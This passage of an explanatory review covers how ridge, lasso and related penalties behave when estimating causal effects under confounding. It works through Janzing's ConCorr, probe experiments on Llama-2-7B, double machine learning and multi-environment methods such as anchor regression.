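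These simulations favour ConCorr because Janzing drew the causal coefficients and hidden influences from the distributions that the estimate of ζ assumes. Lasso was a partial exception because it suits data with a few large effects, but it still succeeded in 55% of cases. When the data were both confounded and scarce, a case for which Janzing has no theory, cross-validated lasso did about as well as ConCorr.

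The standard for success is also modest, since at a relative error of 0.45, the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients is still 82% of |a|². Janzing says he aims only to show that a causal model often needs more shrinkage than good prediction does, not that ConCorr beats other methods.

### A light sensor and the taste of wine

Real data with known confounding are rare, so Janzing and Schölkopf built an optical device to produce some. A webcam in front of a television took pictures, which a laptop reduced to nine pixels and displayed on its screen. The nine pixels were the inputs, and the outcome was the brightness measured by a sensor about ten centimetres from the screen. The confounder was a random voltage that controlled two small lamps, one in front of the webcam and one in front of the sensor. A towel over the screen and sensor kept out daylight, which would have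 been another confounder.

Because they recorded the voltage, they could include it in a regression to obtain the causal coefficients and then leave it out to see the effect of confounding. In a version without confounding, the 2018 method correctly estimated ζ as 0. When they moved the sensor to where it couldn't detect the screen, so that the true value of ζ was almost exactly 1, the method estimated it as 0.77. It also tended to underestimate the values in between.

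Janzing and Schölkopf think the estimate of ζ is too low because of the causal coefficients. Pixels tend to brighten together, and each one adds to the light that reaches the sensor, so the true coefficients lie mostly in the direction with the most variance. This offsets the excess that confounding creates in the low-variance directions. They expect the same problem in many other data sets, since inputs often rise together and all push the outcome the same way. When the estimate is too low, ConCorr applies too weak a penalty.

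Janzing applied ConCorr to 12 data sets from the device. In three of them, the cross-validated model already had almost no error. ConCorr clearly outperformed cross-validation in three of the other nine and never did worse. In two data sets, both methods had a relative error of about 1, so ConCorr did not help where the confounding was most severe.

In his other example with real data, Janzing uses 11 chemical properties of red wines to predict tasters' ratings from 0 to 10. When Janzing and Schölkopf used all 11, they estimated the confounding to be 0 and found that alcohol had by far the strongest effect. Janzing treats the coefficients from this regression as the true ones. He then removes alcohol, which correlates with several other properties and so becomes a hidden confounder.

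Without alcohol, the cross-validated model had a relative error of about 0.8. ConCorr reduced this to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso. The squared error in the coefficients, divided by |a|², fell from about 4 to 0.82 and 0.54. A model in which no property affects the taste, with every coefficient at zero, would have had an error of 1, so ConCorr with ridge was only slightly better than that. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing false effects.

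The wine example also assumes that the full regression is causal, which nobody has tested by changing the composition of a wine. Janzing cites the 2018 paper for a confounding strength of about 0.8 when alcohol is left out, but that paper reports an estimate of 0.62. If 0.8 is right, the method underestimated the confounding here too. When Janzing and Schölkopf removed any property other than alcohol, the estimate was zero or close to it, which they attributed to the weaker influence of those properties.

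Another test used magnetic recordings of brain activity and treated each of ten channels in turn as the outcome, with the other nine as its possible causes. Seven of the estimates were 1.0, and the others were 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The true values are unknown, but not every channel can be an effect of all the others, so at least some of these relations must involve more than the nine channels causing the tenth.

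### The choice of units

The wine data include acidity, density and alcohol, which have incompatible units, so Janzing rescaled every property to a variance of 1. This rescaling conflicts with the theory behind the estimate. If someone measures an input in units twice as large, its values halve and its causal coefficient doubles. Causal coefficients that are unrelated to the inputs' variances in one set of units will therefore be related to them in another.

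Suppose that in the example with 20 inputs, each principal component is one of the inputs. If the analyst measured the ten low-variance inputs in units a hundred times smaller, their variances would rise from 0.01 to 100 and their coefficients would be a hundred times smaller. The largest coefficients would then belong to the inputs with less variance, and the method would estimate much stronger confounding, even though only the units had changed.

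In the simulations for the 2017 paper, rescaling made little difference to the method's average performance, but it could considerably change the estimate for a single data set. Janzing and Schölkopf recommend avoiding rescaling where possible and being sceptical of results from rescaled data. But if the inputs have different units, Janzing sees no straightforward alternative, and he acknowledges that ConCorr has the same problem.

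### Choosing the penalty by experiment

An analyst who can set the inputs in an experiment can choose the penalty without assuming anything about the hidden causes. The analyst fits the model to observational data with several penalties, uses each version to predict the experiment's results, and keeps the one with the smallest error. The experiment can be much smaller than one designed to measure every effect.

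Suppose a model has 30 inputs and the outcome has a noise variance of 4. One penalty gives almost exactly the causal coefficients, while another gives coefficients that add 1 to the average squared error under interventions. If the inputs and noise are normally distributed, an experiment needs about 70 cases for the expected difference between the two penalties' errors to reach two standard errors. Using those 70 cases instead to fit all 30 coefficients by least squares would add about 3 to the average squared error through sampling error, more than either penalty adds.

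The experiment can only help us choose among the models that the penalties produce. Ridge would have to shrink almost every other effect to remove the false effect of the drug that doctors give mostly to sicker patients. But the experiment would show that none of the models predicts well, which neither cross-validation nor ConCorr would reveal.

### Probing a neural network

Emneby and colleagues chose penalties by intervening on neural networks. They studied linear probes, which are regressions that predict some quantity from a network's internal activations. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network represents, but some of that information may not affect the network's output. To test whether a network uses the direction a probe has found, researchers can change the activations along that direction and see whether the output changes as expected.

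Besides the language model Llama-2-7B, they used a small transformer that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next symbol in a random sequence. The process that generates the sequence has three hidden states, and the best prediction depends on how probable each state is, given the symbols so far. The probe had to read these three probabilities from the transformer's activations.

The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. They listed every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, 9,840 in all, and weighted each by how often it occurs. These data had no sampling noise, so a penalty could only make the probe's readings less accurate.

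For each intervention, the researchers made the smallest change to the activations that would bring the probe's reading to a chosen set of probabilities. They then compared the network's prediction with the correct prediction for those probabilities. In Llama-2-7B, they copied birth-year values between people, as described earlier.

They compared the probes with distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by training directly on the results of interventions. The table shows the mean squared errors. The scales differ between the networks, and the intervention errors for Llama-2-7B are in squared decades.

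| Network | How the direction was found | Error in reading the quantity | Error after intervening | Angle to the direction trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.002 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.002 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
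| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, least squares read the quantity most accurately, but changing the activations along the direction it found had almost no effect on the output. Because it puts such large weights on low-variance directions, a tiny change in the activations alters the reading but barely affects the rest of the network. As λ increased, the reading error rose steadily, while the intervention error fell to a minimum and then rose again.

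Ridge came close to the direction trained on interventions, although the researchers used interventions only to choose λ from about a dozen values. Ridge's bias toward high-variance directions does not fully explain this, since the most variable direction in Llama-2-7B had more than 6,000 times the variance of the chosen one. The researchers also checked whether the components that matter most to the least-squares probe might influence the output in combination. In Llama-2-7B, they searched among the 100 components with the largest weights, which together held about 35% of the squared weight, and found no combination that influenced the output.

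### Whether held-out data would have been enough

In the small transformer, held-out data would have favoured the wrong probe. On held-out sequences, least squares had a reading error of 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for the ridge probe that worked best in interventions. Least squares relied on an association that also held in new data, as happens in causal overfitting, but the network did not make its predictions using the direction that least squares found.

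This is an extreme case, however. A single direction held more than 90% of the squared weight of the least-squares probe, and the standard deviation of the activations along it was about a billionth. Rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic are larger than that for numbers close to 1. Part of the result may therefore come from rounding, and a very small penalty might have been enough to remove that part.

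For Llama-2-7B, held-out data did show a problem, since the ridge probe predicted new names better than least squares did. Cross-validation would therefore have chosen some penalty, possibly a good one. Emneby and colleagues do not report how well a ridge probe chosen by cross-validation works in interventions, so their results don't show how much the interventions improved the choice of penalty for this model.

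The small transformer is enough to show that accurate prediction on held-out data does not guarantee that a network uses the direction a probe has found. Showing that ridge usually finds the right direction would take far more evidence than a workshop paper with two testbeds can provide. The researchers tested one language model, one kind of fact and one layer, chosen because interventions worked best there. They also chose λ on the same data they used to measure the final intervention errors, which makes the results look slightly better than they would in a new test. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, but most probes sort activations into categories.

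After intervening with the best ridge probe, Llama-2-7B's predicted decade was still off by about 2.7 decades (the square root of 7.1), compared with 3.7 without an intervention. Training directly on interventions only reduced the error to 2.5, so most of the remaining error did not come from a poor choice of λ.

Unlike most causal researchers, those in the probe study could also easily change a network's activations thousands of times and compare the results for every penalty. A hospital would need a randomised trial to make the same comparison, and for many inputs, such as a patient's age or social background, no trial is possible.

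## Does learning causes always need a stronger penalty than prediction?

Janzing suspected that a causal model generally needs a stronger penalty than a predictive one, and his simulations supported this. Vankadara and colleagues worked out when this is true. In their model, the best causal penalty is larger than the best predictive one when hidden causes add to the fitted coefficients, and smaller when they mask real effects. If the confounders are among the measured inputs, a strong penalty can bring back the bias that the analyst included them to remove.

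### Confounding strength as a share of the fit

Vankadara and colleagues describe the inputs as mixtures of independent hidden causes, which may also affect the outcome directly. Least squares with unlimited data again finds a + g, the causal coefficients plus the confounding error. They define confounding strength as

- ζ = g·(a + g)/|a + g|²

where g·(a + g) is the sum of the products of matching coefficients. If a and g are perpendicular, meaning that a·g is zero, this equals the earlier measure |g|²/(|a|² + |g|²). Otherwise the new ζ can be negative or greater than 1, which the earlier measure cannot.

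The definition makes sense once we ask what ridge regression can do with unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. A penalty of q per example divides every coefficient by 1 + q, so the result is always some multiple of a + g. The multiple closest to a is 1 − ζ. Setting 1/(1 + q) equal to 1 − ζ gives

- best causal penalty q = ζ/(1 − ζ), for ζ between 0 and 1

The best penalty for prediction is zero here, because a + g predicts new cases better than any other coefficients.

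Suppose there are two inputs, with a = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), so only the first affects the outcome, but a hidden cause makes the second look equally important. Least squares gives (1, 1), ζ is 0.5 and the best penalty is 1. Ridge with that penalty gives (0.5, 0.5), which reduces the squared error in the coefficients from 1 to 0.5. But the second input, which has no effect, still has a coefficient of 0.5, and the first input's coefficient is now half its true value. Setting both coefficients to zero would give an error of 1, the same as least squares.

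When a and g are perpendicular, the best penalty leaves a squared error of ζ|a|². As ζ increases, the best penalty grows, but ridge improves less on a model that ignores the data. At ζ = 0.9, the best penalty is 9 and the squared error is only 10% lower than that model's.

### Comparing the two penalties on limited data

With a limited sample, prediction also needs a penalty. Let σ² be the part of the outcome's variance that the inputs cannot predict, and call |a + g|²/σ² the signal-to-noise ratio. For d inputs and n examples, the best predictive penalty is

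- (d/n)/(signal-to-noise ratio)

This is the textbook rule λ = σ²/τ² in another form. If the examples far outnumber the inputs, the best causal penalty is approximately

- (ζ + best predictive penalty)/(1 − ζ)

With 50 inputs, 1,000 examples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the best predictive penalty is 0.05. The best causal penalty is about 0.3 at ζ = 0.2, 1.1 at ζ = 0.5 and 4.3 at ζ = 0.8. With 10,000 examples, the best predictive penalty would fall to 0.005, but the best causal penalty at ζ = 0.5 would stay close to 1.

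Vankadara and colleagues prove that, for any ratio of inputs to examples, the best causal penalty is larger than the best predictive one when ζ is positive, equal to it when ζ is zero, and smaller when ζ is negative. The best causal penalty grows with ζ and becomes infinite at ζ = 1, where setting every coefficient to zero is better than learning anything from the data. The proofs concern uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, in the limit where the numbers of inputs and examples grow in proportion. Simulations with 300 inputs closely matched the predicted errors.

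A penalty therefore has two uses in causal learning. It reduces sampling error, as it does in prediction. It also pulls the average fit away from a + g, which is a drawback in prediction but may help a causal model, because a + g is the wrong target for that model.

### When no penalty, or a negative one, is best

The sign of ζ depends on facts that the data do not contain. Suppose a hospital finds that each extra unit of a drug goes with a hospital stay one day shorter, and that the dose has a variance of 1. With one input, ζ is g/(a + g). Every row of the table is consistent with the same data, even if the amount of data is unlimited.

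| True effect a (days) | Confounding error g | ζ | Best causal penalty q |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3 | −3 | −0.75 |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | infinite |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | infinite |

In the first two rows, doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. This hides most of the drug's benefit in the first row and half of it in the second, so the fitted coefficient is too small. In the last row, the drug prolongs the stay but healthier patients receive more of it, so the regression gets the sign wrong, and no ridge penalty can correct that.

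A negative penalty enlarges the coefficients. Kim and Oh (2025) study this for ordinary prediction in *A Ridge Too Far*. Ridge with penalty q multiplies the coefficient in a direction of variance v by v/(v + q), which is more than 1 when q is negative. q must stay above minus the smallest variance, because below that point the quantity ridge minimises has no minimum. At q = −0.5, a coefficient doubles in a direction of variance 1 and grows sixfold in one of variance 0.6. Kim and Oh argue that this can improve predictions from small samples if much of the useful signal lies in low-variance directions and the model already shrinks too much.

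A negative penalty is dangerous when the goal is to learn causes. In Janzing's model, hidden causes produce their largest false coefficients in the low-variance directions, where a negative penalty also enlarges coefficients the most. An analyst who used one because they wrongly assumed that hidden causes were masking real effects would make the worst errors larger.

Vankadara and colleagues use the name benign causal overfitting for cases in which the best causal penalty is zero or negative, by analogy with benign overfitting in prediction. With more inputs than examples, a zero penalty means the minimum-norm solution. A zero or negative penalty is best when

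- −ζ × (signal-to-noise ratio) ≥ (d/n) × (the larger of 1 and d/n)/(1 − d/n)²

The table applies this condition to 1,000 examples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The last column assumes that confounding hides the same share of every effect.

| Number of inputs | ζ must be at or below | Share of every effect that is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.06 | 5% |
| 500 | −2 | 67% |
| 900 | −90 | 99% |
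| 2,000 | −4 | 80% |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 55% |

When the number of inputs is close to the number of examples, an unpenalised fit has such a large sampling error that almost no amount of masking can justify leaving out the penalty. The same sampling error causes the peak in the double descent of prediction error, since it doesn't depend on whether the target is a or a + g. With 10,000 inputs, the minimum-norm solution keeps on average only a tenth of each coefficient, so it shrinks the coefficients heavily even without an explicit penalty.

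### Why independence rules out masking

Benign causal overfitting disappears if the causal coefficients and the confounding errors are independent. The numerator of ζ is |g|² + a·g. If a and g point in unrelated directions, the products that make up a·g are as often positive as negative, so they nearly cancel when there are many inputs. This leaves |g|², which cannot be negative. Vankadara and colleagues regard this as the most practically relevant case, because the independence follows from the principle of independent mechanisms. They confirm Janzing's conjecture in this case.

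The cancellation is only approximate for a finite number of inputs. With d inputs, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, and ζ is negative when the cosine between a and g is below −|g|/|a|. If there are 100 inputs and g is a tenth as long as a, ζ is negative in about 16% of cases. With 10,000 inputs and the same ratio of lengths, it is practically never negative. When there are many inputs, ζ is negative only if confounding is weak, so a penalty that is wrongly larger or smaller than the predictive one does little harm.

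Independence is harder to defend when people choose the inputs because of their effects. A doctor who knows that a drug works may reserve it for the sickest patients, and a school may give its best teachers to the weakest classes. The help then goes to those who would otherwise do worse, so the confounding opposes the real effect. This happens at the hospital in the first row of the drug table, where the estimate is already four times too small. A researcher who followed the rule for independent mechanisms would shrink it further.

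### When the confounders are in the model

Many studies measure the confounders. A researcher then regresses the outcome on the treatment and every recorded variable that might influence both, and uses the treatment's coefficient as the estimate of its effect. If these variables include every confounder, g is zero and the least squares estimate is right on average. But with hundreds of control variables the estimate is very noisy, so it seems natural to shrink the controls' coefficients and leave the treatment's unpenalised.

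This remedy can produce what statisticians call regularisation-induced confounding. The penalty makes the model attribute too little of the outcome to the confounders. The treatment correlates with them, so its coefficient picks up part of the remainder. For ridge with one confounder, the result that DiTraglia and Liu (2024), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, prove for any number of controls becomes

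- false effect of the treatment = r × a₂ × λ/(R + λ)

Here a₂ is the confounder's real effect on the outcome, r is the slope from regressing the confounder on the treatment, and R is the sum of squared residuals from that regression.

Suppose a drug has no effect on the length of stay, while each unit of illness severity adds one day. Severity and dose each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so r is 0.8 and R is 0.36 per example. The third column of the table shows the false effect when the penalty applies only to severity. The last column shows a method described below.

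| Penalty per example q | Weight on severity | False effect of the drug (days) | False effect with two regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| infinite | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Increasing the penalty moves the estimate steadily from the correct causal effect to a fully confounded one, the opposite of what it does in Janzing's model. An infinite penalty gives the same false effect as leaving severity out of the data.

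The size of the bias depends on r, the correlation between severity and dose. If r were 0.2 instead of 0.8, a penalty of 0.36 would create a false effect of only 0.05 days. DiTraglia and Liu point out that the textbook penalty σ²/τ² depends on how strongly the controls affect the outcome, but not on how strongly they correlate with the treatment.

The theorems on ζ don't contradict this. They assume uncorrelated inputs, so no input's coefficient can include part of another input's effect, and they concern a model's total error over all inputs. Here the researcher cares about one coefficient, and its error can be large even when the penalty reduces the total.

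### Weak confounders and two remedies

In *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis*, Jacobs, van Wieringen and van der Pas (2026) warn that the risk is particularly high for confounders that strongly predict the treatment but are only weakly related to the outcome. Suppose, for example, that a confounder's real effect is 0.3 and its correlation with the treatment is 0.9. The treatment already accounts for most of the confounder's variation, so a lasso penalty of 0.12 per example removes the confounder completely, and the treatment receives a false effect of 0.27. If the confounder were unrelated to the treatment, lasso would keep it with a weight of 0.24, even though dropping it would not bias the treatment estimate.

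As one remedy, Jacobs and colleagues estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded variables, and add it to the outcome model as an input. The equivalent in a linear model is to add the predicted dose without a penalty. The drug's coefficient then depends only on the part of the dose that severity does not predict, so shrinking severity's coefficient no longer shifts the effect of severity to the drug. Their own method, which combines many decision trees for survival data, keeps every variable but shrinks weak effects strongly and leaves strong ones nearly unchanged.

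The other remedy, double machine learning, starts with two regressions, one predicting the outcome and the other the treatment, each from the controls alone. The researcher then regresses the unexplained part of the outcome on the unexplained part of the treatment. In the example, a penalty of q leaves a share k = q/(1 + q) of severity's influence in both unexplained parts, so their false covariance is proportional to k² rather than k. With q = 0.04, k is about 0.04 and k² about 0.0015, so the false effect falls from 0.08 to 0.003 days. With a strong penalty, k is close to 1 and the method helps much less.

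DiTraglia and Liu prove a similar result for many controls. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number of controls p, the bias is of order p/n for the single penalised regression and p²/n² for the two-regression methods, where n is the number of examples. All of these methods converge to the right answer when n grows much faster than p. But for the bias to be negligible next to the sampling error, p must be much smaller than √n with the single regression, and only much smaller than n^(3/4) with the others. For 10,000 examples, √n is 100 and n^(3/4) is 1,000.

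They also propose a Bayesian version that fits the two regressions jointly. Double machine learning usually treats the fitted controls as exact, while the joint model carries their uncertainty into the final estimate. They compared the methods on simulated data with 200 examples, 100 controls and a true treatment effect of 2. The table shows the root-mean-square error and how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true effect, at three settings of the noise's standard deviation.

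| Method | Noise 1: error / coverage | Noise 2: error / coverage | Noise 4: error / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression, controls penalised | 0.17 / 49% | 0.26 / 56% | 0.34 / 73% |
| Two ridge regressions, full sample | 0.13 / 82% | 0.29 / 69% | 0.56 / 71% |
| Two ridge regressions, split sample | 0.22 / 56% | 0.28 / 79% | 0.41 / 88% |
| Joint Bayesian model, adaptive shrinkage | 0.09 / 94% | 0.18 / 94% | 0.35 / 94% |

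With little noise, the single regression had almost twice the joint model's error. At the highest noise level, their errors were equal, because the single regression's lower sampling error made up for its bias. The single regression's intervals were still misleading, since they were about a third narrower than the joint model's and missed the true effect in 27% of the simulations. The ordinary two-regression methods often did worse than the single regression, so a method that removes most of the bias in theory won't necessarily give a better estimate from 200 examples.

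The simulation also makes confounding systematic. Every control raises the treatment by the same amount and, on average, lowers the outcome by half that amount. If the signs of these effects varied at random, the false contributions of the 100 controls would largely cancel.

An analyst who uses a standard ridge penalty assumes that cancellation. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior under which the controls' effects on the outcome are scattered around zero, independently of their relation to the treatment. In many dimensions, two such independent lists of coefficients are nearly perpendicular. DiTraglia and Liu, following earlier work by Linero, show that the analyst therefore assumes almost no confounding from the controls before seeing any data. But somebody who believed that would have no reason to include the controls. The same geometry that makes ζ positive for hidden confounders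 thus implies, under the ridge prior, that measured confounders cause almost no bias.

### Which direction to shrink

Ridge applies the same penalty strength to every coefficient. In the example with a = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), a penalty on the second coefficient alone would have removed the false effect and left the real one intact, but ridge cannot remove the false effect without also shrinking the real one.

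The difference can be much larger in the earlier example of 99 inputs. There, a shared hidden cause gives each input a false coefficient of 0.01, and these coefficients together lie along the direction with the most variance. Suppose the first input also has a real effect of 1. ζ is positive, so the rule implies some shrinkage. Yet the best ridge penalty, about q = 95, lowers the squared error under interventions only from 0.99 to 0.97, and it does so by cutting the estimate for the first input from 1.01 to 0.02.

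A penalty of 99 on the shared direction alone recovers the causal coefficients exactly. The size of the penalty still matters, because the real effect has a small component in this direction. Removing the direction completely would remove that component and raise the error to 1.01.

Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, tested this kind of directional shrinkage in simulations with 400 examples and 80 inputs, 30 of which depended on one hidden cause. They fitted a factor model to the inputs, without using the outcome, to find a few hidden variables that explain why the inputs vary together. This recovered the direction of the hidden cause almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.998. They then combined an ordinary ridge penalty with an extra penalty on that direction.

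The table shows the squared error under interventions when the researchers used the true coefficients to choose the best penalties. The columns differ in how much of the real effect lies in the confounded direction.

| Penalty | Mixing weight 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 7.19 | 4.57 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Extra penalty on the learned direction | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

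Least squares had an error of about 35. The best equal penalty removed most of it, and the directional penalty reduced the remaining error by a factor of 15 to 30. But nobody could choose penalties this way in practice, because doing so requires knowing the correct answer. When Raykov and colleagues chose the same penalties by cross-validation, the directional penalty no longer helped. The error stayed at about 35 for both methods, because cross-validation applied little or no penalty to the confounded direction.

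The inputs alone also cannot show that a shared direction is confounded. If each of the 99 inputs really raised the outcome by 0.01, the data would look the same as with a hidden cause, and a penalty on the shared direction would shrink a real effect. Raykov and colleagues say that fitting a model to the inputs does not establish causality. Their approach also depends on the hidden cause affecting several inputs. In a separate simulation, they added a hidden cause that affected the outcome and only one of the inputs of interest. Even when they adjusted for the true values of the shared hidden cause, their estimates had a mean squared error of about 1.35, compared with 0.012 without the added cause.

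They therefore suggest that, where the confounded direction is known or can be estimated reliably, researchers may consider only changes that don't move the inputs along that direction. In the 99-input example, one such change raises the first input by 1 and lowers each of the others by 1/98. The errors in the coefficients then cancel out, and least squares correctly predicts a rise of 1 without any penalty. If somebody instead raises all 99 inputs by 1, it predicts a rise of 1.99 when the true rise is 1.

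## What do methods that use several environments or causal knowledge add?

Data gathered under different conditions can sometimes show which direction is confounded, which the inputs alone cannot. For example, if two hospitals have equally ill patients but one varies its doses more, the variation due to doctors' habits differs between the hospitals, while the variation due to illness does not. Other methods need only one environment but rely on what a researcher knows or estimates about causes. Either kind of information can make it possible to remove a false effect without shrinking the real ones, which ridge cannot do. If the information is wrong, the result may be worse than that of an ordinary regression.

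### Subtracting one environment from another

Suppose a drug has no effect on the length of a hospital stay. Each patient's dose is the sum of two independent parts, the severity of the illness and the doctor's habits. Each unit of severity adds one day to the stay. In the first hospital, both parts have a variance of 1. In the second, the doctors' habits have a variance of 3.

- first hospital: variance of the dose 2, covariance of dose and stay 1
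- second hospital: variance of the dose 4, covariance of dose and stay 1

Least squares gives a false effect of 0.5 days per unit in the first hospital and 0.25 in the second. The causal Dantzig, a method from 2019 that Berarducci and colleagues later generalised, divides the change in covariance between hospitals by the change in variance. Here that is 0/2, which gives the correct estimate of zero. If the drug had a real effect a, the covariances would be 2a + 1 and 4a + 1. Severity adds the same 1 to both, so the subtraction removes it and the ratio is a.

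With several inputs, the same subtraction gives one equation per input:

- (difference between the two covariance tables of the inputs) × b = difference between the inputs' covariances with the outcome

The solution, b*, is unique only if the environments differ in every direction. If they differ only slightly in some direction, the method divides by a small number there, which magnifies sampling error.

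### Anchor regression

The subtraction above uses differences in variance. *Anchor regression* (2018) uses a recorded outside variable, the anchor, such as the hospital, the period or the batch of an experiment. Analysts need the anchor for training but not for later predictions. They split each of the model's misses into the part that the anchor predicts and the remainder, and then minimise

- average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part the anchor predicts)²

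At γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises a model whose errors differ systematically between values of the anchor. With two hospitals, the second term depends only on the difference between their average errors.

For example, suppose a drug shortens hospital stays by two days per unit. Two hospitals of equal size treat equally ill patients, but one gives every patient two more units than the other. Within each hospital, the dose has a variance of 1 and sicker patients receive more of the drug, so the slope is only −1. The coefficient is then −(1 + 2γ)/(1 + γ), which is −1.5 at γ = 1, −1.9 at γ = 9 and approaches −2 as γ grows.

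This works because the choice of hospital affects the stay only through the dose. If patients in the high-dose hospital were also sicker, and this lengthened their stays by three days, the average stays would differ by one day instead of four. Least squares would give −0.75, and a very large γ would move the estimate to −0.5, further from the true −2.

*Anchor regression* mainly promises stable predictions and variable selection that replicates on new data, which require weaker assumptions than estimating causal effects does. Two environments also provide only one restriction, however many inputs there are. In a simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, one input caused the outcome and the other was an effect of it. Anchor regression with a two-valued anchor did not approach the true coefficients of 1 and 0 as γ grew, although their method did. In the earlier example, where the two hospitals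 have the same average dose, the anchor penalty would not change the coefficient.

### Penalising a difference in error

Kania and Wit penalise the difference between the errors in two environments. In the example with dose variances of 2 and 4, a model with coefficient w has the following errors:

- first hospital: 2w² − 2w + 1
- second hospital: 4w² − 2w + 1

The difference, 2w², is zero at the true effect and positive everywhere else, so adding a multiple of it to the pooled error moves the coefficient towards the true effect. Subtracting in the opposite order gives −2w², and adding a large multiple of that would send the coefficient to infinity. Kania and Wit therefore need an undisturbed reference environment to determine the order. Their method also requires a linear system.

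With several inputs, each environment may be more variable in some directions and less variable in others. Berarducci and colleagues handle this by keeping b*, the point where the difference in error is flat, and replacing the difference with a bowl-shaped function centred there. For one input, this convexified difference is |V₂ − V₁| × (w − b*)², where V₁ and V₂ are the input's variances in the two environments. For several inputs, they do the same along each principal direction in which the environments differ. They then minimise

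- error in environment 1 + error in environment 2 + γ × convexified difference

The last term works like a ridge penalty, but it pulls the coefficients towards b* instead of zero, most strongly in the directions where the environments differ most. With γ = 0, the result is least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, the coefficients approach b*.

Whether this helps depends on why the environments differ. The table shows the fitted effect of the drug when its true effect is zero. In the second column, the doctors' habits have a variance of 3 in the second hospital, as before. In the third, the severity of illness has a variance of 3 instead.

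| γ | Habits vary more in the second hospital | Severity varies more in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1 |

In the third column, the penalty makes the false effect larger. The analyst cannot detect this from the data alone, because they would look the same if the drug really added one day per unit, the part of the dose with the larger variance came from doctors' habits, and the other part came from a hidden trait that shortened the stay. In that case, 1 would be the right answer. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what changed between the hospitals.

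### Stable predictions and causal effects

Berarducci and colleagues prove that, for any coefficients, half the quantity they minimise equals the largest error across a class of environments. The class contains every environment whose variances and covariances stay below a limit, which is the average of those in the two observed environments plus γ/2 times the convexified difference between them. The fitted model therefore has the smallest worst-case error for that class. The proof requires only finite variances, so the relationship may be non-linear and the environments need not share any causal structure.

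The limit allows extra variation in the inputs as long as the outcome responds to it according to b*. In the hospitals where severity varies, b* is 1, and the guarantee covers a third hospital where severity varies even more. A coefficient close to 1 would predict well there, because most of the differences in dose would reflect severity, but it would give the wrong estimate of the effect of changing the dose. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in directions where the two training environments agree.

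A separate theorem gives conditions under which the limit b* is causal:

- The average outcome, given its direct causes, is the same linear function of those causes in every environment.
- The average product of each input with e, the part of the outcome that the causes don't explain, is the same in every environment.
- The environments differ in every direction.

Taken literally, the first condition rules out hidden confounding of the direct causes. But the other two are enough to make b* equal to the causal coefficients, as the example of hospitals with different prescribing habits shows. The second condition holds if the environments differ only through changes to the inputs that are unrelated to the hidden causes. It generally fails if the changes also affect the outcome directly. In one simulation with such a change, the true coefficients were 1 and 0, but the estimated limit was 0.44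 and −0.92. The second input, which received the larger weight in absolute value, was an effect of the outcome.

Cross-validation can choose γ here because it measures the convexified difference on held-out data instead of the prediction error. In the two simulations that met the causal conditions, it selected 30, the largest value available. In the simulation with the direct change to the outcome, it selected 9.2, which moved the model some way towards the wrong coefficients. Cross-validation therefore measures the model's stability between the two environments, which has a causal meaning only if the conditions hold.

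### Tests on cells and on a light tunnel

Berarducci and colleagues first tested prediction on human retinal cells, predicting the activity of one gene from the activity of nine others. One training environment had 11,485 cells without a targeted intervention, and the other had 1,120 cells in which researchers had intervened on one of four genes. The test data came from 417 other interventions. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of these new environments, though usually by a small margin.

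With 100 cells from each training environment, the result reversed, and least squares was better in only 22.8% of the new environments. A correction for confounding should help at least as much with thousands of cells as with 100, so the improvement over least squares in the small sample probably came mostly from lower sampling error. Berarducci and colleagues likewise attribute it to the greater variability of least squares, and note that many of the test environments resembled the average of the full training data.

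The second test used a light tunnel, a physical device whose causal structure is known because its builders designed it. The outcome was the infrared light at one sensor. Five of the 17 inputs were direct causes: two small lamps near the sensor and three colour settings of the main lamp. The researchers had 53 environments with 1,000 measurements each and trained on every possible pair, 1,378 in all. They tested which inputs had a statistically significant effect in the fitted model.

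Cross-validation chose γ = 0 for 521 pairs, which made the method identical to least squares. The table shows the averages for the other 857 pairs.

| Measure | Least squares | Two-environment method |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of the five direct causes found) | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Specificity (share of the other 12 inputs correctly left out) | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| Precision (share of selected inputs that are direct causes) | 0.440 | 0.475 |

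Both methods found about 3.2 of the five causes. The method with higher specificity wrongly selected about 3.8 inputs per pair instead of 4.3, so more than half of its selected inputs were still wrong. The difference in specificity was highly significant in a standard test, but the 857 pairs reuse the same 53 environments, so they provide less evidence than independent experiments would.

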